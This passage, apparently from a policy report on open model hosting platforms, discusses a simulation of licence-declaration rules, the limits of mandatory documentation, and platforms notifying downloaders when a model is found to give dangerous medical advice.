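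Xu and colleagues simulated how platform rules might restore missing licence information. One rule had models with no stated terms inherit them from their ancestors. This had no effect on the seven-step horizon when the platform applied it to fewer than half of these models, partly because many had no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring the models to declare their own terms worked better, moving the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps when applied to half of them and 19.8 when applied to three-quarters. The last figure is very uncertain, since results ranged from 8 steps to more than 30.

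The simulation probably overstates the benefits of mandatory declarations. The researchers assumed that a model would be labelled restrictive if none of its ancestors had clear terms. On a real platform, a busy modifier might pick any answer just to finish the form. The records would then look complete, but the clinic would know no more about the model.

Stricter rules on a hosting platform could drive people to other sites. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain that models are especially difficult for platforms to police because a model can contain harmful material but is also an open-ended tool with many legitimate uses. Asking for better documentation avoids most of this difficulty because the platform does not have to decide who should get the model.

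Platforms could also help distribute corrections. Unlike the developer, a platform knows which of its account holders have downloaded a model. If a developer found that a model gave dangerous advice about blood thinners, the platform could email all account holders who had downloaded it or a known derivative. People who wanted to stay anonymous could decline the notices. The clinic would only have to sign in before downloading and make sure someone read the emails.
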